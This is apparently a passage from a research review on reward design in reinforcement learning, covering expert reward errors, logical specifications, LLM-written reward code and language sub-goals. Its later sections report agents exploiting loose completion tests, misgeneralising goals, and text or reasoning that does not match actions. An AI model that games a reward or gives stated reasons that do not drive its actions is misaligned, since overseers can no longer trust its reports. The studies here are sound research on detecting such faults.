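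Thirty experts took part. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well as the best policy for the task itself. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts (53%) had written a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout.

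What the participants said aloud as they worked helps to explain their mistakes. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) shaped their rewards even though every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

The experts also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms.

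In computer experiments in the same paper, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, first with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were not hungry for an average of about 94,000 steps during training with γ = 0.8, and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

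This is strong evidence that experts can misjudge numeric rewards, at least in one small task, but not that they would have done better with sentences. The experts understood all four states, which are easy to put into words, but wrongly predicted what the agent would do once the rewards added up.

### Where numbers do better

A formula has an exact meaning. Two engineers who apply it to the same recording will calculate the same reward, but two readers of "Pick up the key" may disagree about what counts. The sentence doesn't specify whether any key will do, whether there is a deadline, or whether putting the key down and picking it up again counts a second time. A formula settles these questions, sometimes in a way its author never considered.

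A list of sub-goals also needs numbers before it can train an agent, and people can't choose good numbers by reading the sub-goals. For example, ELLA's limit of about 0.015 on the bonus in one BabyAI task came from a formula, not from the wording of the instructions. A designer who set the bonus at 0.5 because picking up a key seems like half the job would make the same kind of mistake as the experts who ranked hunger and thirst.

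Writing sub-goals in words therefore at most divides the checking into two jobs. People who know the task can check whether the list contains the right events. Somebody still has to check the reward values, which is a numerical problem, but a much smaller one when each sub-goal gives a fixed reward once.

### Logical specifications

One way to get an exact meaning without a weighted sum is to write the objective in logic. Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a small language for this. Each objective has a score between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward follows from these rules:

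a and b = the lower of the two scores

a or b = the higher of the two scores

not a = 1 − the score of a

a ≥ c = 1 if the score of a is at least c, and 0 otherwise

Their example is a cleaning agent whose scores are the shares of a house it has dusted, swept and vacuumed. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the instruction is to sweep and either dust or vacuum. The reward is 0.6, the lower of the sweeping score (0.6) and the higher of the other two (0.9). The calculation needs no weights, and everyone who knows the rules gets the same answer.

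The rules have consequences that the English wording doesn't suggest. In the example, further vacuuming adds nothing to the reward, because sweeping has the lower score. Someone who read only the instruction would probably expect the reward to rise as the house got cleaner. Nottingham and colleagues call their specifications "inherently more interpretable" than weights, but their experiments tested how well agents followed specifications they had not seen in training, not how well people understood them.

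Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a specification can require the agent to have the key within 50 steps and then unlock the door. The extra precision makes specifications harder to write. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes writing them as complex and error-prone, especially for people without training. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists several ways to make this easier, including structured English, graphical tools, automatic translation and learning from examples of good and bad behaviour.

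Some of these aids return to ordinary sentences. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system for translating instructions into temporal logic, has a language model turn the finished formula back into English. A model then scores how well this sentence matches the original instruction in logical structure, timing, time limits and overall meaning. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications*, the user labels recordings of behaviour as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language where possible, without ever having to read a formula. Each label rules out every formula inconsistent with it.

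A similar check exists for numeric rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a person's preferences between sets of behaviour agree with the preferences that a reward implies. The person compares behaviour and doesn't need to read the formula. The measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person thinks, and the designer can't learn from a good score what the reward contains.

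### Reward code and learned rewards

Language models can also write the numeric reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes Eureka, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, as the best-known early system. Eureka gives a language model the environment's source code and has it write a batch of reward functions in Python. An agent trains on each one, and the model then receives a summary of the results, including how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes a better batch. Text2Reward, from the same period, also produces code but relies on continuing feedback from a person.

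A programmer could check each line of the reward code, but the system keeps a reward because agents trained on it do well, so nobody has to understand the code first. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average reward function their system generated fails, and that finding a good one takes several runs. Anyone checking the code would have to read many candidates, most of them useless.

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, measured how complicated such code is. Their task was to keep an object in the grip of a four-fingered robot hand and rotate it, using touch sensors. They extended Eureka's method to an environment with more than 70 variables and compared the best reward from each of five language models with one that human engineers had carefully tuned. Besides counting variables and lines, they calculated the Halstead volume, a measure of the size of a program:

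Halstead volume = number of symbols × log₂(number of different symbols)

The symbols are the operators, such as "+", and their operands. The table's last column gives the number of full rotations per attempt in simulation for the best agent trained on each reward.

| Who or what wrote the reward | Variables | Lines of code | Halstead volume | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 66 | 111 | 2,576 | 4.92 |
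| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 370 | 5.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 31 | 211 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 317 | 5.46 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 27 | 281 | 5.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 994 | 5.26 |

The generated rewards use far fewer variables than the engineers' reward and have between a fifth and two-fifths as many lines. Field and colleagues conclude that they are easier to interpret. This is likely true for an engineer tracing where a number comes from, but they measured only the code, not anyone's understanding of it. Short code can still be hard to judge, as the four-number rewards in the hunger-and-thirst task show. Agents trained on the generated rewards also behaved somewhat differently, rotating the object faster but keeping hold of it for 23 to 24 seconds, compared with 27 for the engineers' reward.

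The same experiments show how much the size of a reward can matter, which a reader would miss by looking only at the list of rewarded events. Eureka's original method adds a fixed bonus for success to whatever reward the language model writes, and with this method none of the five models produced a reward that solved the task. When Field and colleagues let the models scale the bonus and a penalty for failure, and also listed the available variables explicitly, all five succeeded.

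Some rewards have no readable formula at all. Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for examining the inside of such networks. It relies on the fact that the last step of the network is a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers the network computes for an answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of what the network's components contribute, the library can divide the score exactly among those components.

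Nadaf tested whether dividing the score exactly among a network's components explains the score. The library can replace a component's output for a good answer with its output for a bad one and measure how much the score changes. Across about 695 pairs of answers for each of two reward models, the components with large shares of the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most, and the correlations between the two rankings were −0.26 and −0.03. One likely reason is that other parts of the network compensate when a component changes. Someone who read the shares as an explanation would often have picked out the wrong components. Even when the shares are right, they belong to numbered parts of a network, which a person has to interpret before relating the shares to keys or doors.

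### What people understand when they read a reward

Studies of human readers suggest that dividing a reward into named parts helps. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people without training in AI how an agent played a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points in the game, they predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw bars that divided the agent's expected future reward into six named types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

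At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. Those who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, also scored significantly higher than those who had not. The maps made a smaller difference, which might have been due to chance. Success at predicting the next attack varied widely between situations, and no group clearly improved during the session.

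The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy and would not have harmed them. A single total would have hidden this problem. All eight participants who noticed it had seen the bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who had. The bars also showed what the agent expected to receive, not the rule that sets its reward.

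Sanneman and Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) starts from the premise that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where it has misunderstood what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they compared a broad range of explanations for rewards of different complexity. People understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work to understand. Giving people the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information increased their workload. Among the other methods, abstractions, which group related features, best supported understanding and also reduced workload for complex rewards.

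These results only partly favor sub-goals in words. They support short lists of sub-goals, because each extra feature makes a reward harder to understand. But they also suggest that people can learn a good deal from seeing a reward's contents, at least when somebody presents them clearly.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to choose the abstractions automatically. They used a standard method from information theory, which looks for the grouping Z that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

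I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is the features of a state and Y is its reward. The first term is how much information the grouping keeps about the reward, and the second is how much it keeps about the features, which measures the grouping's complexity. A larger β gives a simpler grouping. In *Door Key*, for example, the original formula gives rewards of −0.03, −0.05 and −0.07 to states one, two and three squares from the key. A person who knows only that states near the key have a reward of about −0.05 has less to remember but can be wrong by 0.02.

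In experiments on a navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples, more complex groupings were associated with a higher workload. Groupings that predicted the reward more accurately were associated with a better understanding of its features. They were also associated with a better understanding of what the agent should do, but only in the navigation task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated pictures in the colour task may explain this difference.

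Those groupings simplify an existing reward, so they lose some of its detail. A list of sub-goals can avoid that loss if the agent receives exactly the reward that the list and its scoring rule specify, which is not the case in MiRA.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, separates two things that such studies can measure: whether a person and an agent agree on which features matter and how much, and whether they would choose the same behaviour. Experiments with human participants supported the distinction. It also fits the hunger-and-thirst task, where the experts knew exactly what the four states meant but expected the wrong behaviour. Sub-goals written as sentences help most directly with knowing which features matter.

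### Sentences against formulas

The research that comes closest to directly testing words against symbols is on temporal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications for a team in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases in three formats: a logical formula, a decision tree, and English text with one condition per line.

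The average accuracy was 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. People who knew formal methods did better on average, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants tended to prefer the English text, several because it was closer to natural language, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. In a pilot survey reported in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020), about half of 120 people also chose text over pictures or charts as the best explanation for a robot's mistake in folding a shirt. Preference for a format is therefore poor evidence that people understand it better.

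In the capture-the-flag study, participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the specification allowed. People who read "Pick up the key" could easily make the same mistake. They can picture the agent picking up the key and going to the door, but may not consider that it could pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again.

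The comparison is imperfect because the English text was a line-by-line translation of a formula, with nested conditions and time limits, and a good list of sub-goals would be much simpler. The participants also had to judge whether a specification guaranteed success, which most sub-goals aren't meant to do. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that words make an objective easy to check. Siu and colleagues found that this assumption is common in their own field. Of 25 papers that called logical specifications interpretable, none had tested the claim on anyone but the researchers themselves.

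None of these studies compared how well people check the same guidance when it is given as written sub-goals and when it is given as shaping terms. Studies such as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which a robot names the feature it is unsure about before asking for demonstrations, examine how people correct a reward and don't compare the two formats. The claim that sub-goals in words are easier to check therefore rests on argument and indirect evidence.

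A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant faults in the reward for a task like *Door Key*, show one group the formula and another the sentences with their reward rules, and count how many faults each group found. Given the argument so far, readers of the sentences would probably be better at spotting a missing or useless sub-goal, especially if they could not program. There is much less reason to expect them to notice that the reward for a sub-goal is too large, or that the agent can collect it twice.

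## What do readable sub-goals reveal about the agent, and what do they leave hidden?

Sub-goals written in language can give a designer information about the agent as well as its reward. People can compare the sub-goals with the task before training starts, and a count of completed sub-goals shows how far the agent gets during training. Some agents also name their current sub-goal while they work, which can help explain a failure. But an agent can complete every sub-goal by following some other rule that happens to fit the training levels, so readable sub-goals don't establish what it has learned to aim for.

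### Before training: checking the plan

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) checked a language model's plans before training any agent on them. They wrote reference lists of about 3.6 sub-goals each for 20 MiniGrid tasks, then asked Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, for a plan for each task. On average, its plans covered 54.8% of the reference sub-goals. The average plan had 8 sub-goals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference list. The model tended to spell out small movements, such as "Turn left to face the wall", where the reference list had "go to the key".

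These scores are rough because they depend on shared words. A sub-goal in the plan matched one in the reference list if it contained at least half of the reference's content words. By this rule, "Walk to the door" matches "Unlock the door" because it contains one of the two content words. "Open it with the key" doesn't match because it contains neither, although it describes the right event. An extraneous sub-goal, such as turning left, isn't necessarily wrong, since the agent may well have to do that on its way to the key.

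A person would make fewer of these mistakes. The 20 plans contain only about 160 short sub-goals, which take a few minutes to read, much less time than training an agent on a bad plan. A newer model would probably write better plans, but checking them would be just as quick.

The designer can check every sub-goal only if the full list exists before training. ELLM's language model generates new sub-goals whenever the agent meets a new situation, so the designer can read a sample in advance but not the full set.

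### During training: following progress

A log of completed sub-goals shows where an agent gets stuck, which may not be clear from its average reward. Suppose that in *Door Key* the first two sub-goals each add 0.1, once per attempt, and that two agents have the following records.

| Share of attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up the key | 90% | 47% |
| Unlocked the door | 4% | 47% |
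| Reached the green square | 0% | 0% |
| Average extra reward | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Both agents earn the same average extra reward, but they need different help. Agent A nearly always finds the key but almost never uses it, so the designer might start some attempts with the agent at the door, holding the key. Agent B unlocks the door every time it has the key, but it has trouble finding the key and, once through the door, the square.

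The log would work equally well with a has-key flag and a door-open flag. Words become more useful when there are hundreds of possible events, as in L-AMIGo's MiniGrid tasks. Mu and colleagues plotted which goals the teacher network proposed as training went on. In one task, the agent had to pick up a ball in a locked room. The teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key and putting it in certain places. It settled on picking up the ball, the task itself.

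The teacher's goals were messier in a harder task, where the agent had to find a magic wand and kill a minotaur with it. The teacher began with useless goals, such as finding staircases and slings, and at one point proposed throwing stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work. It turned to the wand only later. Anyone who knows the game could have spotted the stone-throwing phase from the goals alone. Mu and colleagues also tried arbitrary numbers as goals, and the same person would have needed a list of what each number stood for to understand those.

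This sequence is only indirect evidence of what the agent can do. The teacher earns reward for proposing goals that take the agent long enough to reach, so its move away from doors suggests that the agent had learned to open them quickly, but doesn't show how reliably it opened them.

A zero in a log can also be misleading, because it can mean either that the agent never completed the sub-goal or that the completion test didn't detect it. In a small training run by Hounwanou and colleagues, the log recorded no completed sub-goals because the test was written for different wording than the language model used. The log showed that something was wrong, but finding the cause meant comparing the plans with the test.

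### In use: agents that name their next sub-goal

In some agents, an upper level chooses the next sub-goal and states it in words, and a lower level takes those words as an instruction and chooses the actions. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes such an agent. According to Nasir and colleagues, Jiang's team found that the agent could recombine its skills on new tasks because instructions are made up of reusable parts.

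This arrangement can help locate a failure. Suppose a version of *Door Key* has a red key, a blue key and a blue door, and the agent picks up the red key. If the upper level's command was "Pick up the red key", the upper level chose badly. If the command was "Pick up the blue key", the lower level carried it out badly. A person who sees a wrong command can also step in and type the right one, a further benefit that *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (2021) points to.

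Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, trained a two-level agent on tasks much like *Door Key*. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to find an object of the right colour, place it on a sensor to open a gate, and eat the apple behind the gate. The researchers first recorded pairs of people, one typing instructions and the other carrying them out. They trained the lower level to imitate the second person, then froze it so that later training could not change it. The upper level issued a command every eight steps. It learned from both the typed instructions and the task reward, and it learned none of the tasks when trained on only one of them.

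Freezing the lower level kept the commands readable, because the upper level could then use them only in the sense that the human players had given them. If both levels had learned together from the task reward, they might have come to use "Move back", for example, to mean "Fetch the red key".

The commands also provide a clue to why the harder tasks were hard. "Drop it" was more common in those tasks, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the upper level was correcting the lower level's mistakes. For comparison, they trained a single-level agent that also had to predict the typed instructions. It learned the easier tasks but not the harder ones, so in this experiment sub-goals were more useful as commands than as prediction targets.

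### Agents that describe their situation

Other researchers have kept a single level and added an output that a person can read. In *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) gave BabyAI agents instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". At every step, a simple classifier had to predict the agent's current objective from the network's internal state. Training with this classifier made the internal state easier to read. A new classifier, trained later on recordings of the agents, was more accurate for agents trained this way than for ordinary ones.

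The correct objective depended on the instruction and on which objects the agent had already visited, so it was still "green ball" even if the agent walked straight to the box. The classifier therefore showed whether the network contained information about what the agent should do next, which may differ from what it was about to do.

STRAT, the prediction task that Nasir and colleagues introduced in September 2026, extends this idea to a short text on the agent's position, its goal and sub-goal, whether its last action helped, and what it is carrying. Only 24 of the text's 90 words and symbols ever change. The simulator derives the correct sub-goal by working backwards from the goal through the rules of the task. The agent never receives the correct text, the goal or the rules as input, and it sees only the 5 × 5 squares in front of it.

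Nasir and colleagues compared agents trained with and without STRAT on 60 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, with ten runs of each. The tasks fall into four groups of 15.

| Group | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Both kinds of agent succeeded |
| Medium | First create the object by walking and picking things up | STRAT did better on all 15 tasks |
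| Hard | Also place one object beside another | STRAT did better on 40% of the tasks; neither kind of agent solved the rest |
| Hardest | Line up two objects along the way | Neither kind of agent succeeded |

They also tested how easily a classifier could extract information from the agents' networks, with higher scores for information it could learn to extract from few examples. The stage of the task was easy to extract from the STRAT agents' networks but not from those of ordinary agents. This is unsurprising, because STRAT trains the network to output the current sub-goal. More interestingly, the classifier could also tell from the STRAT networks whether the target was in view, which no part of the text mentions. But some of the difference may come from success itself, since an agent that never gets far in a task gains little from tracking its target.

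Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text to see which mattered. On two medium tasks, agents that predicted only the goal and the sub-goal did badly, as did ordinary agents. On the first of these tasks, their average reward was about 0.1. Agents that predicted only their position and last action did well, and removing the position from the full text made results much worse. Nasir and colleagues compare this to a traveller who knows which landmark to look for but not how to get there. The sub-goal is probably the part a designer most wants to read, but it did not by itself help the agent learn.

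Nasir and colleagues describe the text as a readable account of what the agent believes. It does not control what the agent does, however, because the text and the action are separate outputs of the same network:

features = network(everything the agent has observed so far)

action = output 1(features)

text = output 2(features)

Changing the text from "The subgoal is to pick up the key" to "The subgoal is to pick up the ball", or deleting the second output, would not change the agent's action. As in the BabyAI experiment, the correct sub-goal is the one the agent should pursue, so an agent could describe it correctly while pursuing a different one. The part about progress comes closer to describing the agent itself, because its correct answer depends on whether the agent's own estimate of future reward has just gone up or down, not on a measured distance.

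### When the agent learns something else

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that misgeneralises in this way still acts competently in a new situation, but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expresses, and so earns little reward.

In one experiment, an agent moved through mazes with keys and chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which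 it was already carrying.

The reward in this experiment was correct, and a designer could have expressed it accurately as "Open a chest". A log from training would have looked normal, because an agent trying to open chests behaves almost the same as one trying to collect keys when keys are scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because it came across them more often than it could open a chest.

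*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from incompetence. Under its definition, the agent can still do what the designer intended, but its behaviour fits some other goal. This can happen whenever several goals fit the training situations equally well. Wording the sub-goal more clearly doesn't change that if the sub-goal only determines the reward.

More varied training levels can help. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Door Key*, a designer could move the key around and add other objects of the same colour.

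### Does the agent use the sub-goal?

In L-AMIGo and in two-level agents, the policy receives the sub-goal as input, so the words can affect what the agent does next. In BEACON, the policy never receives the milestones, which only determine the reward, so rewording one after training can't change the agent's behaviour. The agents in *Words as Beacons* did about as well whether or not the policy received the sub-goal, so good results don't show that an agent uses the sentences it receives.

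Experiments on robots show how little an agent may use the language it is given. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never saw the instruction succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the images alone. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced its instruction with "xxx".

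Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two leading models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but comparatively little to instructions that named an absent object. Such an agent could receive "Pick up the key" in a room without a key and behave much as before.

Many agents now write text before they act, and in some cases a person can use it to predict what they will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared language-model agents' stated decisions with their actions. When the agents had to mark their decision explicitly, the action differed from it in only 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.8% for another. A program that searched for the decision in free text had found mismatches of 26.4% and 22.0%, mostly because it mistook options the agents had mentioned and rejected for their decisions.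 A decision about the next action is an easy case, though, because a sub-goal that takes fifty steps leaves more room for the agent to do something else.

The match was looser in a study of driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examined models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plan a path. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only on example drives planned a path that fitted its stated manoeuvre 60.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only an accurate path raised this to 73.6%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 82.5%, but made the path slightly less accurate. The last figure may be somewhat too high, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels for the network that gave the consistency reward and judged the final results.

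The same researchers then edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 of the scenes. Even for the model trained to be consistent, the planned path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of cases and the text did in 18.2%. Only 7.6% of cases had both responses and gave the hazard as the reason in the text. Foutter and colleagues also point out that text could always fit the action and still be a justification that plays no part in choosing it.

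### Changing the sub-goal to see what happens

Researchers can test whether the words affect the action by changing only the words. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short piece of reasoning before each group of ten movements. The researchers used ten simulated tabletop tasks set in the same scene, so that the picture didn't reveal the task. They replaced the name of the object in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

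| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows show that the reasoning affects what the robot does. The instruction was equally wrong in both, but correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Trinh and colleagues had expected correct reasoning to bring the robot within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance, but it remained 38 points below. In about three-quarters of the attempts in the second row, the reasoning named the wrong object and the robot still did the right task, so readers can't rely on the text to tell them what the robot will do.

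Text-based grid worlds, which are closer to *Door Key*, provide similar evidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act at once. The action followed the transplanted reasoning. The study also suggests that the agent sometimes has the information it needs but fails to turn it into the right action. A correct description of the situation, such as STRAT provides, would not reveal this kind of failure in advance.

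For an agent that receives sub-goals in *Door Key*, the test could work as follows:

1. Build levels in which a key and a ball are equally easy to reach, and check that the agent has learned to fetch both.
2. Run the agent twice from the same starting position, once with "Pick up the key" and once with "Pick up the ball".
3. Record which object it picks up first.
4. Repeat this over many levels and calculate the effect of the sub-goal:

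effect = P(ball first, given "Pick up the ball") − P(ball first, given "Pick up the key")

If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the effect is 0.85 and the sub-goal largely determines which object the agent fetches. If both are 0.50, the effect is 0 and the agent ignores the sub-goal. Recording which object the agent picks up matters because success at the original task could drop just because the new words confused the agent. Trinh and colleagues scored only the original task, and most of their substitute objects were not in the scene, so their robot often could not have done what the altered text described.

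Rewording the sub-goal without changing its meaning is a weaker test. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changes to the instructions barely affected one robot policy, and the researchers considered both that it understood language well and that it ignored language altogether. Only changing the meaning can distinguish between these explanations. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a more controlled version of the test. It compares the movements a policy would make under different instructions at the same recorded moments, without carrying them out. This avoids differences that build up over an attempt, but it can't show whether the agent would eventually have fetched the right object.

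These tests don't work on an agent that never sees its sub-goals, so the designer has to change the level instead, for example by moving the key to an unusual corner or replacing it with a ball of the same colour. If the agent walks to the old corner or picks up the ball, it has learned something other than "Pick up the key". The designer can discover this only by building a level where what the agent learned and the sub-goal lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did by adding more keys than the agent could use.

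## Does the agent get paid for what the sentence says?

An agent's extra reward comes from the completion test, so the sentence matters only as far as the test reflects it. This causes no trouble in *Door Key*, where one line of code can check whether the agent is carrying the key. When the only evidence is a camera image or a caption, the test has to estimate whether the event happened, and it can be wrong. If the test for "Pick up the key" also rewards the agent for picking up a ball, the agent learns to pick up small objects, and nobody could tell this from the list of sub-goals. Someone who can't follow a numeric formula knows that they don't understand the reward, but a clear sentence with a faulty test can make the same person wrongly confident that they do.

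A test can give a false positive, rewarding behaviour that does not satisfy the sentence, or a false negative, failing to reward behaviour that does.

### What ELLM paid for

Du and colleagues checked which goals their method, ELLM, rewarded. They sorted the goals the language model suggested in Crafter into four groups, then compared each group's share of the suggestions with its share of the rewards.

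| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | Attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Senseless goals made up a sixth of the model's suggestions but a third of the rewards. Relative to how often the model suggested them, they were rewarded almost twice as often as sensible ones. This is because the test counts a goal as achieved if the agent attempts the action in front of the right object, whatever the result. An agent can "attack" any plant it walks up to, but it needs wood and a crafting table to make a sword. The same test occasionally rewarded agents for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which produces no stone.

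With a shorter set of examples in the prompt, senseless goals accounted for 54.8% of the rewards, yet agents did about as well in pretraining. Rewarding each goal only once per episode probably limited the harm, because an agent that has attacked one plant gains nothing by attacking another.

The simulator generated the captions in those experiments. To test the method without this help, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Because its captions were full sentences with more varied wording, such as "You collected a sapling from the ground", they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. They then measured how often each real achievement triggered each possible reward in recordings of an expert agent.

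The test missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed every case of "chop grass", because people had described the result (a sapling) and not the action. Du and colleagues give no overall rate for false positives but call the rate significant. Many of the false positives involved goals that shared a word. For example, an agent that chopped a tree was also likely to receive the reward for "chop grass".

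In three runs of each, agents trained with this captioner did somewhat worse than agents with perfect captions, but still fairly well. This may be partly because Du and colleagues applied the captioner only to steps on which the agent's action had succeeded. A captioning mistake could therefore credit the agent with the wrong goal, but the agent could not get reward just by wandering around.

### Similar sentences, different events

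Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested rewards computed from screen images by vision-language models, which process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on recordings of expert play. The agents played the original version of Crafter, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a MiniGrid task with a long sequence of instructions. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the instruction with the current image. The other, ELLM−, was a variant of ELLM that used instructions written in advance by experts and compared them with changes in what the agent saw.

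Before training any agents, the researchers took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and altered one half of each pair so that it no longer matched. In *Door Key*, their changes would look like this:

- The instruction becomes "Do not pick up the key", while the recording still shows the agent picking it up.
- The recording runs backwards, so the agent appears to put the key down.
- The instruction is to pick up the key and then unlock the door, but the recording shows the two parts in the wrong order.
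- The recording stops after the agent picks up the key.

A sound test would give all of these low scores, but the reward models gave them high ones. Cosine similarity depends heavily on shared words, and "pick up the red key" differs from "pick up the blue key" by only one word. It is also not very sensitive to the order of events, because the encoder compresses the whole sequence into a single vector.

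The errors also showed up in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, it received rewards for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, the tests also missed many real successes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, which look unlike the pictures the models learned from.

### Which error does more harm?

In an earlier study, *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) isolated the effect of a loose test. They trained agents in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with instructions from game forums. They replaced the learned test with a program that compared the agent's behaviour with the correct sequences of moves, and then relaxed the program's rules. For comparison, they trained a neural network on 5,000 labelled clips to do the same job. All the agents in the table also received a novelty reward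 for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Language reward added to the novelty reward | Learning score | Training runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full reward for an exact match only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Half reward for a partial match as well | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| As above, but in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

The learning score is the area under the learning curve, so it is higher when the agent starts to succeed earlier. An exact test raised the score slightly, though the gain could be due to chance. Giving half the reward for half the task cut the score by two-thirds. Ignoring the order of the instructions nearly stopped learning. In one room, the agent had to fetch a key and then return to a door near the start, but it kept collecting the reward for the last instruction, walking to the door, without fetching the key.

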